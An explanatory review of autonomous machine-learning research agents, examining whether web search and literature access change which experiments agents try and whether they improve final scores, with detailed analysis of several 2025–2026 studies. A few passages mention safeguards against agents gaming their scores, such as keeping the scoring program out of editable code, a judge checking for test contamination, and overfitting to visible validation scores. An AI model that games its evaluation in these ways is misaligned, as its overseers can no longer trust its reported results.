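# How web search and other tools change the behaviour of autonomous research agents

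## What an autonomous research agent is and what web search gives it

An autonomous research agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that runs machine-learning experiments with little human help. It proposes a change to a program, writes the code, runs it, reads the score and chooses what to try next, repeating this for hours or weeks. The program is usually a much smaller model, and the aim is to make it train faster or score better.

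Automated experimentation is older than language models. Engineers have long used AutoML, a family of methods in which a fixed algorithm varies the settings or design of a model. Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that AutoML systems tend to pick the next variation at random or by a kind of simulated evolution. A language model, unlike these systems, can read papers. It starts with what it learned in training and can look up more if someone connects it to the web. Researchers disagree about how much web access matters.

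### One pass of the loop

Take an invented example. An agent is improving a small language model, and the score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

A token is a word or a piece of a word, N is the number of tokens in the validation text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.28 is what a model would get by spreading its probability equally over e^3.28 ≈ 26.6 tokens.

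The current best version of the program has a loss of 3.28. The agent starts by reading the log, a file with an entry for every earlier experiment, and finds that doubling the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) made things worse. So it leaves the learning rate alone and proposes a different activation function, a small formula inside each layer. It edits the lines that define the function, trains the model, and gets a loss of 3.26. This is lower than 3.28, so the agent keeps the edit, and the edited program becomes the current best. Next, the agent lengthens the warm-up at the start of training and gets a loss of 3.27. This is better than the program it began with but worse than the current best, so it reverts the edit, records the failure in the log, and starts another experiment.

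Under the keep-or-discard rule, the agent keeps a change if it improves on the current best score and reverts it otherwise. Every experiment starts from the current best version and has to beat it immediately, so the rule favours small steps.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) wrote the loop out as a fourteen-line algorithm and ran it for about ten weeks to design an image classifier. Their log had seven fields for each experiment: title, motivation, the published result behind the idea, the exact change, the budget, the result, and whether the change stayed in. The agent had to write down its reasons and budget before each run, so it could not fit them to the outcome. It then submitted the job and ended its turn, and a small script prompted it again when the job finished. A typical run took about two and a half hours.

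The rule does not account for chance. Two runs of the same program with different random starting values seldom end at exactly the same loss, so some of the drop from 3.28 to 3.26 could be noise. Safdar and Saadeldin lacked the resources to repeat every accepted change with several starting values. Their agent kept one change that gained 0.01 percentage points of accuracy and later discarded another that gained the same amount, so it had some discretion over marginal changes even with a written rule.

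Automated research systems usually use a single score to decide what to keep, rank or continue. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found this in 17 of the 21 systems they audited for *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*.

### The minimal version: autoresearch

Wang and colleagues treat autoresearch as the template. It is a small code repository that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch* that three files matter. prepare.py downloads the training data and holds the evaluation code, and the agent does not change it. train.py contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. program.md contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English, and the human edits it.

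Every training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. Because the time is fixed, a larger model gets fewer training steps, and a change counts as an improvement only if it gives better results within five minutes on that particular machine. Karpathy accepts the drawback that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

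The score is validation bits per byte, a close relative of the loss above:

bits per byte = (sum of −ln p over all tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

The loss is divided by bytes because loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. Shorter tokens are easier to predict individually, so an agent could lower the loss per token by changing the vocabulary without predicting the text any better.

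In Karpathy's two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Kahn reports that applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, let the loop run overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. He also helped release pi-autoresearch, a plugin that keeps the state of such a run in a single file (Willison, 2026).

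Karpathy has described the agent as a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". But none of the three files is a search tool. The user starts a coding agent such as Claude or Codex inside the folder, and whether that agent can search depends on how the user has set it up. Two people who have both run autoresearch may therefore have given their agents different access to the web.

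### The harness and its tools

The user sets up the harness, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a time budget. The model only produces text. When it writes a request to run a command or look something up, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

An agent normally has two tools for using the web. A search tool takes a query and returns a list of pages or papers, and a fetch tool returns the text of one of them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning, uses a typical pair. Its search tool returns up to ten results with short highlights, and its fetch tool returns a page's stored text. Each run can make up to 50 searches and fetch up to 100 pages. After each web result, the agent revises a set of brief notes, which stay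 available when the harness shortens the rest of its working history. Runs without search have the same time budget and the same instructions, except for an added sentence in the prompt about having no web access.

Parts of the harness other than the tools can change an agent's score by themselves. When Cole and colleagues told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an electric aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher (on a scale from 0 for the starting design to 100 for an estimated ceiling), although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Anyone who adds a search tool and also rewrites the instructions or extends the deadline will not know which change caused a difference in the score.

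### Four things that "web access" can mean

Some agents with "web access" can only read search results and ordinary pages, such as documentation, blog posts and forum answers. Others can read research papers, often through a separate service that searches a preprint server and returns full texts. An agent may also be able to download code, either as a package to install or as a whole repository, along with models that other people have trained and datasets they have collected.

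Experiments differ a great deal in the outside access they give agents. Cole and colleagues let the agent read text from the web but block all downloads, by running the search and fetch tools outside the sealed environment in which the agent's code runs. The tools also read a stored copy of the web dated 1 October 2026 instead of the live one, to keep out later material. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent began with no outside access, but from the second phase on it could search preprints, query the documentation of code repositories, and browse a hub of models and datasets. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) set their agents a pretraining task in which the experiments could download nothing while they ran. The researchers put the training data in place beforehand.

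*PostTrainBench* (2026) is at the other end. It gives the agent a base language model, one powerful graphics processor, ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The agent has to raise the model's score on a given test. It may use data from any source, but it may not train on the test's questions (contamination) or submit a different model from the one it received. A second language model judges whether the agent followed these rules.

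A model can replace some of the reading with memory. Its training text included many papers and manuals, so it can often name the relevant method without looking it up. Memory works less well for recent publications, exact details such as the arguments of a little-used function, and subjects on which little has been written. Safdar and Saadeldin chose a problem of this last kind partly for that reason. It concerned an unusual form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of its input to each other, and they expected what the agent had learned about the common form to be partly wrong for this one.

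Code is an in-between case. An agent can rewrite a small package from memory or retype twenty lines from a page it has fetched, but a large library is much harder to reproduce. It basically can't recall pretrained models or datasets. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't give the agent its billions of parameters, and although an agent can generate artificial training data, it can't remember a million real photographs. A result about reading therefore may not hold for downloading. If agents do well on a task with full internet access, the cause may be a good dataset they downloaded rather than an idea.

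### Kinds of change and kinds of score

To tell whether search alters what an agent tries, it helps to distinguish configuration changes from code changes. A configuration change alters only settings, such as the learning rate or the width of the model, while a code change alters the program itself, for instance by adding a new mechanism. In Safdar and Saadeldin's record, raising the learning rate to 0.001 was a configuration change that improved accuracy by 0.77 percentage points, and attaching an extra classifier partway through the network was a code change that improved it by 0.60 points.

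Changes can also be classed as incremental or ambitious. An incremental change is a small variation on the current best, while an ambitious one brings in a new mechanism or starts again from a different design. Configuration changes are often incremental and code changes often ambitious, but the same record has clear exceptions. The programme's biggest gain came from adding a feed-forward layer to the model's attention blocks, which raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%. The log lists this as a configuration change because the code already had a setting for it. It lists enlarging a filter from 3×3 to 5×5, a very small step, as a code change.

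Ning and colleagues had a similar problem counting changes to model architecture. They found 157 in 1,197 trials, or 13.1%, and called this a lower bound because agents assigned to speed or optimization sometimes rewrote the program's structure too. Any count of "bold" experiments depends on who labels them and how. The distinction between bold experiments and small variations matters most on a plateau, a long run of experiments in which few changes help and those that do help little, because that is where one hopes for more than small variations.

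Scores also come in two kinds. The 3.26 in the example is a validation score, measured on text the model did not train on. The agent sees this score after every run and uses it to decide which edits to keep. After a few hundred of these decisions, some of the kept edits will suit that text more than text in general. A hidden score comes from test cases that the agent can neither see nor query while it works. On 21 of their tasks, Cole and colleagues graded the same finished work both ways, and it scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see. (The gap is 12 points without two tasks whose practice data deliberately came from a different domain.) When asked to forecast this gap, the agents predicted 5.5 points.

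Ning and colleagues kept their scoring program outside the code that the agents could edit, so no agent could just print a better number. This protected the score but did not hide it, because the agents still read the result of every trial. They were therefore optimizing a validation score.

### Two questions about a search tool

Giving the agent in the example a search tool could change which experiments it runs, and it could lower the final loss. Either effect can occur without the other, though people often conflate them. The agent might read about a new attention mechanism, spend six runs on it, discard them all, and finish at 3.20, the same loss it would have reached by adjusting settings. Or it might run the experiment it had already planned, but look up the right arguments for a library function, get the code working on the first attempt instead of the fifth, and spend the hour it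 saved on something that lowers the loss.

Cole and colleagues changed agents' behaviour while barely changing their average score, though they did so with an instruction and not a tool. They gave agents a finished piece of work and one more hour to improve it. In half of the runs, they also told the agents to test each change against the existing version and to return that version if nothing proved better. The agents returned the work unchanged in 18% of those runs, compared with 3% of the others. The difference in average score was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7.

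The log is enough to describe what an agent tried, but finding out whether the tool improved the final result requires an ablation, a comparison in which only the tool differs, and preferably a hidden score to compare. In both cases, uptake matters. This is the share of runs with access to the tool in which the agent uses it. If the agent ignored search in most runs, the average over all runs measures the effect of offering search, which may be quite different from the effect of using it.

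There are three competing views of how search affects agents. The first is that it changes what they try, moving them from adjusting settings towards new mechanisms they would not otherwise have proposed. The second is that it improves their final scores by giving them outside methods and facts. The third, sceptical view is that search makes little difference to strong agents, because they already know most of what they would find and mainly struggle to make known methods work on the problem at hand.

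## The case that reading the literature changes what agents try

A language model produces a proposal by continuing the text in its context. After a month on one project, most of that text is the agent's own log. If the last thirty entries record changes to settings, the next proposal will probably be another change to a setting. Search might change what the agent tries because a paper about a different mechanism gives the model other text to continue from.

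The best evidence that reading the literature changes what agents try comes from Safdar and Saadeldin. Their agent ran 42 experiments without access to the literature, then 21 with it. Both sets used the same dataset and ended with networks of about the same size. What the agent tried changed completely. It is much harder to say whether the papers caused the change, because the researchers changed the agent's instructions at the same time.

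### The design task

An image classifier turns a photograph into a stack of maps called channels, each recording where one learned feature, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears. An ordinary vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. Safdar and Saadeldin ruled out attention between positions. In their design, the channels attend to each other, so the network can learn that fur and whiskers go together, but it can't use attention to compare the top left of the picture with the bottom right. Instead, convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) combine neighbouring positions. The agent had to find out whether such a network could compete with ordinary ones of modest size.

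The starting version classified 69.67% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The agent was a single off-the-shelf language model that worked through a command line and ran one experiment at a time, changing one thing in each. People wrote the brief, fixed breakdowns and decided when each phase was over. The whole programme took about 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), including later phases on two harder datasets.

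### Forty-two experiments without papers

The first six experiments raised accuracy to 92.52%. Four of them helped, by an average of 5.71 points, but nearly all of the gain came from the first, which tested the feed-forward layer.

The agent's next seven experiments mostly changed the training settings. It raised the learning rate, shortened the warm-up and stopped the network from randomly skipping layers during training. It also reorganised the network from three stages into four. Five of the seven changes helped, by 0.32 points on average, and accuracy reached 94.11%.

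After that, progress nearly stopped. Only 6 of the next 29 experiments helped. They added 0.17 points on average, or just under one point in total. More than two-thirds of that gain came from experiment 21, in which the agent switched off two techniques that blend training images together. The 21 experiments after it added a total of 0.31 points.

The agent never ran short of proposals on this plateau. It tried a higher weight decay, lighter distortion of the training images, a longer warm-up and then a longer one still. It tried the same distribution of layers in experiments 19 and 36, and the same way of cutting up the image in experiments 18 and 38, and discarded the change all four times. (Repeating them was defensible, since the training settings had changed in between.)

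Only two of the 42 experiments changed the code. Experiment 30 added a learned multiplier to the output of each layer and gained 0.01 points. Experiment 42 rescaled the vectors that attention compares and lost 0.88. Both ideas come from published work. The agent must have known them from its training, because it had no way to look anything up.

### What changed with literature access

The researchers then gave the agent its literature tools and revised its instructions. It changed the code 16 times in the next 21 experiments. By Safdar and Saadeldin's count, it introduced eight new mechanisms and cited more than 24 papers, compared with two mechanisms and no papers in the first phase. Accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%.

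| | All 42 experiments before | The 29 on the plateau | The 21 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 2 (5%) | 2 (7%) | 16 (76%) |
| Accepted changes | 15 (36%) | 6 (21%) | 8 (38%) |
| Average gain per accepted change, in points | 1.70 (0.29 without the first) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy at the end | 95.10% | 95.10% | 96.59% |

The log applies the labels "code" and "configuration" unevenly, but the same shift is visible without them. Roughly half of the first 42 experiments adjusted part of the training recipe, such as the learning rate, the warm-up, the weight decay or the distortion of training images. In the next 21, the agent worked on the network instead and never adjusted the recipe, unless one counts the weights on some newly added parts of the loss.

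After the agent got its papers at experiment 43, accepted changes gained an average of 0.19 points, compared with 0.17 during the plateau before it. The plateau is the fair comparison because the agent had already made the easy improvements and couldn't make them again. The average for all accepted changes before the papers was 1.70 points, but most of that came from the feed-forward layer, one of 15 successes, which gained 21.41 points. Without it, the earlier average is 0.29, which still includes the easy improvements.

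So each success was worth about the same as before, but successes came more often. Multiplying the number of successes by their average size, and dividing by the number of experiments, gives the gain per experiment:

plateau: 6 × 0.17 / 29 ≈ 0.035 points

with literature access: 8 × 0.19 / 21 ≈ 0.07 points

After the plateau, the agent progressed about twice as fast, even though gains get harder as accuracy approaches 100%. On the plateau, it cut the error rate by about 17% in 29 experiments, from 5.89% of images to 4.90%. Afterwards, it cut the rate by 30% in 21 experiments, from 4.90% to 3.41%. The network ended the second stretch slightly smaller, with 5.81 million parameters against 5.99 million, so a larger network doesn't explain the faster progress.

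The doubling is weak evidence that the agent did better, though the evidence that it tried different things is far stronger. The rise from 6 successes in 29 to 8 in 21 could easily be chance. If the period made no difference, a rise at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (one-sided Fisher test). Single experiments also dominate both totals, and without repeat runs, some of the accepted gains are probably due to luck.

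### Which ideas came from papers

Four ideas from the literature produced 1.24 of the 1.49 points gained in this stretch.

Extra classifiers partway through the network contributed the most, 0.74 points over three experiments. They give the early layers a more direct training signal than the final output does. Convolutional position encoding, a small filter that helps preserve information about where in the image each value came from, added 0.26 points. Two other ideas added 0.12 points each. One was SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer in which one half controls how much of the other half gets through. The other was a learned temperature, which sets how sharply attention concentrates on a few channels.

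The remaining 0.25 points came from setting the size of one filter to 3×3 throughout the network, a configuration change unrelated to any paper.

The 1.24 points are under 5% of the total rise of 26.92 points since the start, and about a quarter of what remains after subtracting the gain from the first feed-forward layer. Safdar and Saadeldin describe this remainder inconsistently. In the caption of their attribution table, they describe it as dominated by code changes from the literature, but in their text they attribute the larger share to settings tuned in the first phase. The numbers in the table support the text.

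Several published ideas lowered accuracy, including a learned bias for each pair of channels, a gate on the output of attention, and a different way of normalising the layers. In a later phase, the agent adapted a method that sets two spatial attention patterns against each other, but it lost 0.91 points when applied to channels. Most of the literature on attention concerns the kind that the brief prohibited, so the agent could rarely use a published result unchanged.

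Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent selected and adapted ideas but invented none of these mechanisms, and they compare it to a well-read research assistant. They also observed that it kept returning to a small set of familiar, well-cited papers. This weakens the case that reading the literature changed what the agent tried, because those are the papers a language model is most likely to remember without a search tool.

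### Permission and instructions arrived with the papers

Suppose the timing of code changes had nothing to do with the boundary. There were 18 code changes in 63 experiments, and the chance that 16 or more of them would fall in the last 21 is

p = Σ C(18, k) · C(45, 21 − k) / C(63, 21), summed over k = 16, 17, 18

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This is again a one-sided Fisher test, and it gives about 7 in a billion.

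The number is weaker evidence than it looks. The test assumes independent experiments, but the agent built each one on the last. Six of the 16 code changes are versions of the extra classifiers and four concern the position encoding, so two good ideas account for ten of them. Six of the 16 also only altered a number, such as the size of a filter or the weight on a loss. Leaving those out lowers the count to 10 of 21 and raises the probability to about 1 in 8,000. That is still small, and it's hard to believe that nothing happened at the boundary. But several things happened there, and the test can't show which was responsible.

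The agent gained access to the literature, but its amended brief also permitted changes to the code, encouraged new mechanisms, and required the agent to cite a concrete earlier result for every proposal or label the proposal as its own extrapolation. Any of these could raise the share of code changes. An agent newly allowed to edit code will edit more of it, whether or not it reads anything. The rise in citations from 0 to more than 24 is even weaker evidence, because the agent previously had no way to find papers and was not required to cite them.

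How much permission matters depends on what the agent could do before, and Safdar and Saadeldin contradict themselves on this. Their description of the phases lists code editing among the agent's tools from the start, and the agent did change the code in 2 of 42 experiments. In their record of human interventions, however, the brief permits code changes only at the phase boundary. Perhaps the agent always had the technical means to edit code, but the early brief steered it towards settings. If it was free to edit code all along and rarely did, the papers and the new instructions must account for much of the jump. If it wasn't, much of the jump came from lifting the restriction.

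The paper also gives different causes in different places. Its results section calls the range of actions open to the agent "the single most important lever" on its productivity. Its discussion of lessons credits the citation rule with moving the agent from settings to mechanisms, saying the rule forced each proposal to start from an outside reference instead of the recent log. The limitations section accepts that the paper can't cleanly separate the effect of literature access from that of the new instructions, and that a controlled test would introduce the changes one at a time. The limitations section is right, and one run can't support the claim that the range of actions is the most important lever.

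The later phases give some idea of how much the instructions alone could change what the agent tried. In the next phase, on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the agent could still read papers and edit code, but 9 of its first 14 experiments were configuration changes. The researchers had asked it to re-tune the training recipe for the larger network. At some point in this phase, they noticed a plateau and rewrote the instructions to put structural innovation ahead of tuning. Of the last 17 experiments, 15 changed the code. The researchers do not say exactly when they rewrote the instructions, so the timing only suggests that the rewrite caused the shift, but the agent had the same access to papers throughout.

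In the final phase, on the much larger ImageNet-1K dataset, the brief offered five example directions, and the agent ended up trying a version of each. All its experiments changed the code and only two succeeded. (The same study also traces much of the agent's caution to the keep-or-discard rule.)

### Evidence from other projects

An agent may propose new mechanisms without reading papers if its prompt permits and encourages them. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran a version of autoresearch on English text, proteins and drug-like molecules. The agent had no literature tool, and its prompt encouraged it to explore the architecture. It introduced gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU, a form of attention that shares more of its computation, and learned scaling of each layer's contribution. A second set of runs used the same loop,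 but the prompt prohibited changes to the architecture, so the agent could only tune settings. The agent read no papers in either set of runs, so a few lines of instruction were enough to determine whether it redesigned the architecture or only tuned settings.

This weakens the claim for SwiGLU. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent adopted it after getting literature access, but a current model can evidently produce it from memory. The comparison is less informative about the other mechanisms, because Wijaya's agent worked on ordinary transformers, and the usual recipes for those don't apply to Safdar and Saadeldin's problem.

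Permission to edit code may not be enough to keep an agent's changes varied, though. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) follows autonomous loops that can edit code freely. On one language-modelling task, the first 50 or so iterations contained a broad mix of changes to the optimizer, the architecture and the data. By iteration 200, 74% of the accepted edits modified the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer settings, some of them as small as moving the warm-up from 200 steps to 220. This figure covers only accepted edits, so the agent may have proposed bolder ones that failed. Still, the pattern is close to the plateau that Safdar and Saadeldin describe, even though this loop had full permission to change the program. An agent needs something besides permission to keep proposing mechanisms, and a supply of papers is a reasonable candidate.

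Changing the prompt can also change what agents try. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) added one paragraph to the prompt asking the agent to draw on mechanisms from other fields. The agent began combining several mechanisms earlier than before, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its best results did not improve.

A second before-and-after case has a similar problem. SkyPilot, a company that makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, describes in *research driven agents* an agent that tried to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors. Working from the code alone, the agent began with small adjustments to the innermost loops. Four of these changed the speed by between −2.8% and +0.9%, which the company attributes to noise. After reading papers and studying rival projects, the agent moved on to fusing operations,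 so that the processor passes over the data once instead of two or three times.

One of these fusions clearly came from the reading. The agent noticed that the GPU versions of llama.cpp already combined two steps that the CPU version ran separately. The CPU code alone would not have shown that a fusion was missing. But the agent had also learned from its failures. After the first four experiments, it concluded that memory speed was the bottleneck and that it should reduce memory traffic, which fusing operations does. An agent without papers might also have arrived at fusion, but more slowly. The company also found other projects' code more useful than the papers, so "reading the literature" may be too narrow a description of what helped.

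Paper Lantern (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, although the company was testing its own product, a tool that searches research papers and returns advice on implementing them. It ran autoresearch for 100 experiments with the tool and 100 without. Both agents could change the code and use ordinary web search, so those permissions can't explain a difference between them, but chance could, because each setup was run only once.

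The agent without the tool cited no papers and tried standard techniques, while the agent with it tried ideas from 25 papers. One of these ideas was AdaGC, a method published in February 2025 that limits unusually large training updates separately for each parameter, and it worked on the first attempt. It seems the agent would not have tried AdaGC without the tool.

Yet the list of techniques from the run with the tool contains few new mechanisms. Of its 14 entries, eight adjust settings such as the batch size, weight decay or the optimizer's momentum, and two more change the learning-rate schedule. Only four add or replace part of the model or the training algorithm: SwiGLU, which the other agent also found, AdaGC, and two normalisation methods that failed. This agent took better-informed settings from the papers at least as often as it took new mechanisms. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent,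 whose brief asked for mechanisms, did find mechanisms in the literature.

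## The case that retrieval improves final results

People who think search raises the final score, as well as changing what agents try, usually mean search built into the experimental loop. An agent that reads only at the start has to predict what information it will need. An agent that can still search after thirty experiments has results that show what its program does badly, and it can look for information about those weaknesses.

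Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVODUET* that retrieval improves final results because a loop without search can draw only on what the model learned in training and what it has found out during the run. The loop stalls if the next improvement depends on something else, such as how to use a recent version of a library.

Most of the tests use evolutionary program search, a relative of the keep-or-discard loop. The harness keeps a population of programs with their scores, instead of only the current best. In each round it picks one program as the parent, usually a high-scoring one, and shows it to the model along with a few others. The model writes a modified version of the parent, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the harness decides whether to add it to the population. A program that scores below the best can therefore stay in the population and lead to high-scoring versions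 later. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind, and OpenEvolve is an open-source reproduction of it.

### One search at the start

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) at Google and KAIST built *MLE-STAR*, an early system that searched the web. It enters Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to train the best model for a given dataset. They had noticed that language models fell back on familiar methods, proposing logistic regression (a simple statistical technique) even for a contest about recognising toxic comments. So MLE-STAR first searches the web for several models that suit the task, with example code for each in case the language model doesn't know them. It trains and scores them all, starts from the best, and averages its predictions with those of the others, adding models for as long as the score rises. Then it refines the program one block at a time,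 using the language model's own suggestions.

MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of the contests, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier system. But it also had new ways of refining code and combining models, so the difference doesn't measure what search alone contributed. MLE-STAR dates from June 2025, and current models may need less help choosing a method.

### Research before every attempt

DeepEvolve, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, searches in every round. The harness picks a parent program and five others as inspiration, then goes through six steps:

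1. Plan: a language model writes five to ten search queries. Its instructions ask for practical ideas early in the run and "bold, high-impact shifts" later.
2. Search: a second model looks up each query and summarises the results in under 300 words.
3. Write: a third model drafts three to ten ideas, rates each for originality, potential and difficulty, and writes up one of them with pseudocode.
4. Code: a coding model edits the program, and a debugging model gets a few attempts to repair it if it crashes.
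5. Test: the evaluator runs the program and scores it. A program that still crashes gets zero.
6. Select: the program goes into a database of up to 25, from which the harness draws the next parent.

DeepEvolve improved on the starting program in all nine tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, but they report results without the research steps for only two.

| Task | Starting program | Best without research | Best with research |
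|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule prediction | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

In the first task, the program trains a network to predict the side effects of drugs. Without research, the best program was a direct modification of the starting one, and nothing built on it did better. With research, the best program came after five successive modifications. The score combines accuracy with its standard deviation over repeated trainings. The printed formula adds half of each, which could never reach 0.79, so the second half presumably rewards a small standard deviation. The extra 0.018 could therefore reflect higher accuracy, less variation between trainings, or both.

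The second task is to pack circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program scored badly because it was written for exactly 26 circles and often returned invalid packings for other numbers. Most of the improvement came from fixing these failures, and evolution without research achieved 91% of it.

The remaining 9% is hard to believe. Liu and colleagues define the score as the average total radius for 26 to 32 circles. Adding six circles of radius zero turns a packing of 26 circles into a packing of 32, so the best possible total can't fall as the number of circles rises, and the average can't exceed the best total for 32. Jeong and colleagues give the record for 32 circles as 2.940, below DeepEvolve's reported average of 2.981. They also list DeepEvolve's result for 26 circles as 2.582, short of the record of 2.636. Either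 some of the packings were invalid or the score isn't the average that Liu and colleagues describe.

The remaining result, on molecules, also has problems. Liu and colleagues give one score per condition and report no repeat runs. They didn't match compute between conditions either. A round with research includes extra calls to plan, search, summarise and write, so the model does much more reasoning before it edits the code. Turning off "deep research" removes the planner and the writer as well as the web, so some of the gain may come from planning. They also don't report any filter to stop the searcher from finding published solutions, which is a particular worry for circle packing because the record results are public.

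It is also unclear how much the published ideas explain DeepEvolve's gains on the other seven tasks. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues mark some of the proposed ideas for six of the nine tasks as placeholders, unused or never implemented. For one fluid dynamics task, the model wrote an advanced solver that the program never called.

### Three ways to connect search and solving

Jeong and colleagues compare three search arrangements. In joint search, the model writes its own queries and uses a search tool while writing the new program. Their version requires at least one search per round. In sequential search, as in DeepEvolve, research always comes before coding. In two-level search, the queries run in their own loop inside the main loop, and the model can skip this inner loop.

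EvoDuet is a two-level system. Each round begins with a gate, a single model call that reads the parent program, the run history and the ten most recent search records. The model lists the relevant information it already has, the findings of earlier searches and experiments, and the information still missing. It then chooses whether to retrieve new web pages, look up stored pages, or write the next program without documents.

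If the model chooses to retrieve, the inner loop starts. Ideally, one would judge a query by the program it leads to. For a task where higher scores are better, the best query would be

q* = argmax over q of score(program written with the pages that q returns)

But this would mean writing and testing a program for every query, so EvoDuet has the model predict the score instead. The model writes a query, gets up to five pages, and predicts for each page the score of a program that used it. It keeps the three pages with the best predictions, updates its list of gaps, and writes another query. After three cycles, the remaining pages go into the prompt for the new program. The harness later stores the program's real score beside those pages, so the model can see it at the next gate.

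For example, in one run a model had to route a quantum computation on a chip where only certain pairs of qubits can interact, using as few swaps (operations that exchange two qubits) as possible. In the fifth round, the model judged its stored documents too general, searched, and found a paper on a router that gives less weight to operations further ahead. It added this rule, and the number of swaps on a 20-qubit device fell from 19,953 to 18,030. Every later best version kept the rule. The final program needed 14,835 swaps, 2.3% fewer than the best earlier one.

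The predictions in that round were poor, though. The parent program scored 6,957, the model predicted scores between 6,963 and 6,968 for the three pages, and the new program scored 11,326. Across 4,324 retrievals, predicted and real scores have a rank correlation of 0.86, which Jeong and colleagues take as support for the method. But the correlation doesn't show that the model can distinguish useful pages from useless ones, because most new programs score near their parents, and a model that always predicted slightly above the parent's score could also get a high correlation.

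### What EvoDuet gained

To compare tasks with different scales, Jeong and colleagues measure how much of the distance to the best published result a run covers:

gap closed = (best score in the run − starting score) / (best published score − starting score) × 100%

The EvoDuet experiments covered 21 tasks, including spacecraft routes, number theory and predicting how well language models train. With one new program per round, adding EvoDuet to OpenEvolve raised the average from 74.1% to 78.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 61.3% to 82.3% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The average for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fell by 14.4 points. EvoDuet's best runs beat the earlier record on eight tasks and matched it on three, although two of those eleven programs reuse published solutions.

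These averages count only the best run on each task, which favours a method whose results vary more between runs. With GPT-5.6-Luna, EvoDuet's best run beat OpenEvolve's on ten tasks and lost on four. Its average run was better on ten tasks, worse on nine and the same on two.

About half of Gemini's 21-point gain comes from three spacecraft tasks on which it made no progress without search. When it wrote eight programs per round instead of one, it did very well on all three without search, and better than EvoDuet had with one program per round. On these tasks, search made up for a small number of attempts.

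Search helped most where there was room to improve. Jeong and colleagues looked at 126 combinations of task, model and number of programs per round. Where OpenEvolve alone had closed 20–40% of the gap to the best published result, the median gain from EvoDuet was 17.5 points. In the 75 combinations where OpenEvolve had closed at least 80%, the median gain was zero. Some of this pattern is luck, because a baseline that happened to do badly is easy to beat. But a run that has nearly matched the best published result also has little left to gain from search.

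### When to search

The main evidence against joint search is one pair of runs in which GPT-5.6-Luna had to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The model made a similar number of queries in both runs over 100 rounds, but with joint search it kept getting the same pages.

| | Joint search | EvoDuet |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 185 | 201 |
| Distinct addresses returned | 85 | 248 |
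| Share of returned addresses that were repeats | 88.1% | 62.4% |
| Gap closed on hidden test data | 27.7% | 84.5% |

The joint run stopped improving after round 50. A plausible explanation is that a model that writes queries while it edits code tends to search for the same thing repeatedly. EvoDuet doesn't entirely prevent this. In the quantum run, 79 of the 94 retrievals named the same proposed change to a software library, and the model never got the code for it.

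The averages are less clear. For the noise task, Jeong and colleagues report 0.0% of the gap closed without search, 43.2% with joint search and 84.5% with EvoDuet. For a problem about sets of integers, they report 14.8%, 42.9% and 76.0%. They describe these as averages over four runs, but their detailed results don't agree. In those results, EvoDuet averages about 32% on the integer problem with one program per round and 54% with eight, and 76.0% matches its best run with eight. On the noise task, OpenEvolve without search averages 22.1% elsewhere in the paper, because three runs closed none of the gap and the fourth closed 88.4%. EvoDuet raised the average score on that task from 0.607 to 0.702 but the best score only from 0.713 to 0.715, so search made a good result much more likely there but hardly improved the best one.

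A third comparison uses the best of up to four runs on each of three tasks. The sequential scores are DeepEvolve's previously published results, which used older models.

| Task | No search | Joint | Sequential | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule prediction | 0.8496 | 0.8474 | 0.8149 | 0.8524 |
| Burgers' equation (fluid flow) | 0.6937 | 0.6919 | 0.6666 | 0.7846 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.635983 | 2.635980 | 2.581971 | 2.635983 |

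Joint search did no better than no search on any of the three tasks, and EvoDuet had a large advantage only on Burgers' equation. This matters because most ordinary research agents with a search tool use it jointly, in the middle of other work.

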